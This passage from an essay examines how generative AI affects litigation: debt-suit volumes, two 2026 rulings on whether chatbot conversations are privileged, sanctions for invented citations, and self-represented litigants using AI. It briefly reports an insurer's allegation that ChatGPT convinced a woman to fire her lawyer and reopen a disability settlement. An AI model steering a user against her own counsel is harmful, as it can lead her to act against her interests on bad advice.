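For debt buyers, cheaper legal work mostly means more suits. David Engstrom told The New York Times that technology lets them buy and analyse large batches of overdue accounts and profit from smaller balances than before (*It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026). This matches the theory section's prediction that a lower cost per suit makes small debts worth suing over. In the states with data, about half of debt suits have historically been for less than $2,000.

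The biggest filers now bring a larger share of debt suits than they used to. Pew Charitable Trusts reports the share filed by each state's ten most frequent plaintiffs.

| State | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| Virginia | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Wisconsin | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Minnesota | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Connecticut | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| North Dakota | 66.7% | 67.9% |

Nobody has shown how much of this growth comes from AI. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit, suggested in 2025 that AI was part of the reason, noting that contract cases rose 21 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023 while other civil cases did not. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, so it cannot explain that year's rise. Contract cases include evictions and foreclosures, and debt suits had slowed during the pandemic, so some of the increase was probably a return to normal. Older software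 that fills in templates may account for more of the growth than language models do.

Vendors now sell generative AI for the parts of debt collection litigation that templates handle badly. Litmas AI's *AI for Debt Collection Litigation* advertises software that reviews account records and prepares complaints, requests for default judgment and papers for collecting the money afterwards. The page gives no evidence of how many collectors use such tools or how well they work. The company warns that agreements, statements and letters may give different dates or balances for the same account, and a defendant who never responds won't catch such errors.

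People being sued far outnumber new plaintiffs. The federal courts had 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, while creditors file at least 2 million debt suits a year, by Pew's estimate for 2022. A 2 percent rise in debt suits would add about as many defendants as there are people who use the federal courts without a lawyer.

In 2026 Virginia and Washington passed laws that require debt collectors to provide a recent statement, the original contract or other documents showing that they are suing the right person for the right amount, Pew Charitable Trusts reports. Both laws also require courts to confirm that the documents are accurate. Software makes it cheaper for large collectors to provide the documents, so the laws will protect defendants mainly where court staff have time to check them.

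## Court rulings and single cases

In February 2026, two federal judges ruled differently on versions of the same question, whether a litigant must hand over conversations with a chatbot when the opposing side, such as an employer, demands them. The question matters most to people who have no lawyer or rarely see theirs, because they are the most likely to explain their whole case to a chatbot.

### Two rulings on chatbot conversations

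In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between a client and her lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Under the work-product doctrine, the other side ordinarily can't demand material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes and drafts.

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, and represented herself after her lawyers withdrew. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied Gilbarco's request for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the case. The request came 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence, which was reason enough to deny it, but he also rejected it on its merits. The federal rule for civil cases protects what a party or her representative prepares for trial, so Warner did not need a lawyer to qualify. She would lose that protection only by disclosing the material to Gilbarco or in a way that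 made it likely to reach Gilbarco. Patti did not think that typing into ChatGPT counted as such a disclosure, because such programs are "tools, not persons".

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read them.

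Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they typed, trained on it and might disclose it to others, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude says it cannot give, though Rakoff considered this a closer call. Rakoff also ruled that sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged, and that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege for that information.

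Heppner's documents did not count as work product either. In Rakoff's view the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* notes that both judges applied existing law to AI instead of making new rules. Above the Law argues that the rulings may be consistent. Warner had no lawyer in a civil case, where the rule expressly covers a party's own work, while Heppner had lawyers in a criminal case. But Rakoff disagreed with a 2021 civil ruling from his own district that protected a plaintiff's material without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. The two judges therefore seem to differ about whom the doctrine protects.

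Rakoff could reject that earlier ruling because one trial judge's decision does not bind another. A third federal ruling followed in Colorado, in *Morgan v. V2X*, which Mealey's discusses alongside these two. In August 2026 the law firm Bodman was still contrasting Heppner's case with Warner's. Its *Client Use of Generative AI During Litigation May Make Privileged Info Discoverable* (2026) warned that Warner's win gives nobody blanket protection.

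### What a lawyer's instruction changes

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the chatbot might arguably have acted as their agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case in which an appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant working for a law firm. On the same logic, a client who uses a chatbot to make a timeline her lawyer asked for is helping the lawyer prepare. Material made at a lawyer's request can also be work product. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that any use of AI destroys privilege.

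An instruction alone would not solve the confidentiality problem if the client used an ordinary consumer account. A contract that stops the provider from training on the data or sharing it would help, and law firms and large companies are better able to get one.

The table applies each judge's reasoning to four kinds of user. The judges decided only Warner's situation (first row) and Heppner's (second row). The other entries are extrapolations.

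| Who uses the chatbot | Patti's reasoning | Rakoff's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A person with no lawyer | Protected | Not decided |
| A client acting on her own, although she has a lawyer | Probably protected in a civil case | Not protected |
| A client following her lawyer's instruction | Probably protected | Arguably protected |
| A lawyer with a confidential business account | Protected | Probably protected |

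The second row describes many poor defendants. A public defender's client who gets two hours of her lawyer's time may well ask a chatbot about the charges, and under Rakoff's reasoning prosecutors with a warrant could read what she typed. A company's employees are more likely to have lawyers who tell them which tool to use. Defenders could take a minute to warn clients at the first meeting, but some clients will already have told a chatbot their story.

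Warner's case also shows that legal protection alone can achieve little. She had asked for two reports on internal investigations by Gilbarco's lawyers. Patti read them privately, as she had suggested, and then let Gilbarco keep them secret. He treated both sides alike, but the company's lawyers had interviewed witnesses for those reports, while Warner's ChatGPT records seem to have held mainly her own analysis. She could have questioned the same witnesses under oath but never did, apparently because she was waiting for documents. Patti explained that such questioning can reveal which documents exist, but by then the deadline had passed.

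### Sanctions for invented citations

Damien Charlotin's database of AI errors in court listed 2,184 rulings worldwide on October 12, 2026, according to a count by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 around the end of 2025. Some entries record only a warning, not a sanction.

| | Self-represented people | Lawyers |
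|---|---|---|
| US rulings in the database, October 2026 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) |
| US rulings with a fine or fee award | At least 24 people by March 2026 | 158 by October 2026 |
| UK tracker, 100 entries | 64 | 18 |

The American rows come from Vaquill and Strom. The last row comes from Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which also includes suspected and disputed cases.

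Judges appear to fine lawyers more readily than self-represented people. About 27 percent of the rulings on American lawyers list a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The share for self-represented people can only be estimated. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court counted 239 American rulings on lawyers in the database. Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn, whom Willison (2025) quotes, had already found that self-represented people accounted for most of the American cases. If they still did, judges had fined no more than about one in ten of them.

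Judges have other penalties, though. In examples from Charlotin, a Canadian judge ignored a self-represented person's invented cases, and a Florida judge made a man who admitted his mistake apologise to Tesla's lawyers and pay $921. But a Wyoming judge threatened to strike a self-represented defendant's whole motion to dismiss over one fabricated case. That can be worse for a defendant than a fine, because if the judge strikes her only response and she doesn't replace it in time, she again risks a default judgment.

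English judges have taken a similar view. The Law Society of Ireland reports that the Court of Appeal found it "entirely understandable" that a mother without a lawyer had used AI, although some of the cases she cited did not exist. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* describes a High Court judge who said false citations were as unsatisfactory from a person without legal training as from a lawyer, but that the penalty might differ.

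These counts include only mistakes that a judge noticed and wrote about, so they do not show who makes more mistakes, as Lee warns about his own. A company's lawyers routinely check the citations of an opponent who has no lawyer, while a tenant seldom has the means to check theirs. The database may therefore miss more of the errors that lawyers make against unrepresented people. Supervision does not always prevent such errors. Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court* describes an English firm where a junior lawyer failed to check references "even when told to do so by the AI itself", and her supervisors did not check them either.

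Everyone has the same duty to verify citations, but it takes some people much longer. Suppose a brief cites 12 cases. A lawyer with a research subscription might need five minutes per case, or an hour in total. A tenant representing herself might need 40 minutes to find each case, read it and decide whether it supports her, or eight hours in total. Federal opinions are free online, so she can at least check that a federal case exists. Deciding whether it supports her argument is harder, and people who pay for better software still have to do it. Roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool involve a product sold to lawyers.

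### Limits on AI-assisted filings

Some courts have added requirements to filers' general duty to be accurate. One federal judge in Oklahoma requires anyone who uses generative AI to name the tool and certify that a person has checked the result. A state court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate from both lawyers and self-represented people but decided against it.

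Rules like these apply to both sides, but a firm that appears before the same judges every month will know them, and a person filing her first case may not. Other orders single out people without lawyers. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that a growing number of courts have warned self-represented filers that using generative AI could lead to fines or dismissal. The firm, which advises businesses, tells defense lawyers to watch for false citations and "capitalize on the emerging local rules". Galanter thought repeat players gained from knowing which rules would matter, and this advice gives them one more to use.

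A judge can also refuse filings from a single litigant. Donald Sauve of Minnesota sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge with a handwritten complaint, which the federal court dismissed. Three months later he returned with typed papers and 50 additional filings that he produced with ChatGPT and Claude. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again and ordered that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice", according to TechSpot. The order burdens Sauve but spares his ex-wife, who is probably also a one-shotter, from answering more filings.

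*UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) describes new guidance emphasising how hard it is to get interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the hearing. The guidance is part of the tribunals' effort to reduce a backlog. It saves employers from urgent hearings on weak claims, but it could also discourage some workers with good claims, who have just lost their wages and need the money soonest.

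Long AI-written documents can also hurt the person who submits them. One worker sent a tribunal four documents, totalling at least 47 pages, that the judge thought AI had written. She found them repetitive and hard to follow, and said she would have understood his points more easily in one document "using their own words", the Law Society Gazette reports. That advice favours people who write well, and is harder to follow for someone who uses a chatbot because English is not her first language.

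### Unauthorised practice and Markovic's reforms

Rules against practising law without a licence could prevent people without lawyers from getting legal advice from chatbots. In March 2026 New York legislators were considering a bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the tools' owners, according to Strom. A landlord's lawyer could still use AI, because the lawyer gives the advice, but a tenant without a lawyer would lose her only source of legal advice. However, a right to sue might also push companies to make their tools' answers more reliable.

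An insurer has already tried a similar claim under existing law. It sued OpenAI for unauthorised practice of law, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If it did, she may have been badly advised. The suit also shows how a repeat player can use a law meant to protect the public to sue the supplier of its opponent's legal help.

These rules also affect privilege. A company that wants to avoid such suits has good reason to make its chatbot tell users that it is not a lawyer. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer, and Rakoff counted that answer against Heppner's claim of privilege.

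Markovic proposes two reforms that would help people use AI rather than restrict their access to it. First, he would train "justice tech workers" to advise unrepresented people on using AI legal tools responsibly. He argues that people with little legal knowledge cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong. A trained worker could also ask for the decisive facts that laypeople left out in the experiments. But a worker who goes beyond explaining the software could face the same accusation as Upsolve's volunteers in New York, so states would probably have to change their licensing rules first.

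Second, Markovic wants courts to require reasonable verification of both legal authorities and factual claims in the kinds of case where one side often has no lawyer. Verifying facts matters more in debt suits, where a collector is more likely to get the balance wrong than to cite an invented case. The audit of California default judgments found many errors that collectors should have corrected. The requirement would burden bulk filers most, if someone at the court enforces it. Tenants and debtors would have to verify their claims too, but the "reasonable" standard would let judges ask less of them than of a law firm.

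Markovic predicts that without these reforms, AI will "only entrench and amplify" existing inequalities, but "only" goes further than the evidence. More people have represented themselves in federal court without either reform, though few of them won. His worry that wealthy parties will sue more people mostly concerns state courts, where the evidence is thinnest.

### Two people who litigated with AI

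The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices investment markets, sued Matthew Brown and his company. Brown defended himself for most of the case, using several commercial language models, software to search his documents, and AI agents with specialised jobs. This was far more elaborate help than most people without a lawyer have. The tools helped him research the law, draft papers, prepare to question witnesses and test his own arguments for weaknesses. The judge still granted the agency partial summary judgment on liability, so Brown lost at least part of the dispute over whether he broke the law. As of September 26, 2026, the court had not decided the remedies, such as what he would have to pay.

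The abstract of Brown's article about the experience appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026). He concludes that AI can make self-representation feasible in more cases "without equalizing institutional power". In his experience, organising and checking the software's work may matter more than having the best model. The software was cheap, but running it took a great deal of time and technical skill, which a tenant with two jobs is unlikely to have.

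His account is unusually detailed and candid about the loss, but he is the defendant in an unfinished case, and parts of the account rest on his memory. Nobody can tell whether a lawyer would have done better, because the agency may have had strong evidence. Even a win would not have shown that the agents were the reason for it.

Four universities rejected Stanley Zhong, who had a 3.97 grade point average and scored 1590 out of 1600 on the SAT, the standard college admissions test. He and his father, Nan, believed that the universities had discriminated against Asian Americans and decided to sue. About 80 lawyers and organisations did not take the cases, some because the universities had far greater resources. In early 2025 the Zhongs used AI to draft and file the complaints.

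By the time MLex reported on the suits in 2026, they had won several procedural victories, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss. Zhong says AI also helped them answer a threat to make them pay the other side's legal fees. Without AI, the universities might never have had to respond, so for this family it closed the gap in access to the courts. But surviving a motion to dismiss only lets part of a case continue, and the suits had not led to a ruling on the merits or a settlement. Zhong has no legal training and speaks English as a second language, but he manages software engineers at Google, so his experience is a poor guide to what most people could do with the same tools.

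By contrast, AI may have hurt a plaintiff without a lawyer in another case from the same article. James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer, says she filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believes that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something". He represented the other side, so he had little reason to overstate the strength of her claim, though as a lawyer he may be inclined to favor hiring one.

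Each story shows that a result is possible but not how often it happens. If 40,000 people a year used AI to sue on their own and 1 percent did well, there would be 400 success stories a year, even though the other 99 percent got little or nothing. Failures are easier to find. Charlotin collects rulings in which AI harmed someone's filing, but Strom notes that no database tracks how often people without lawyers use AI and win.
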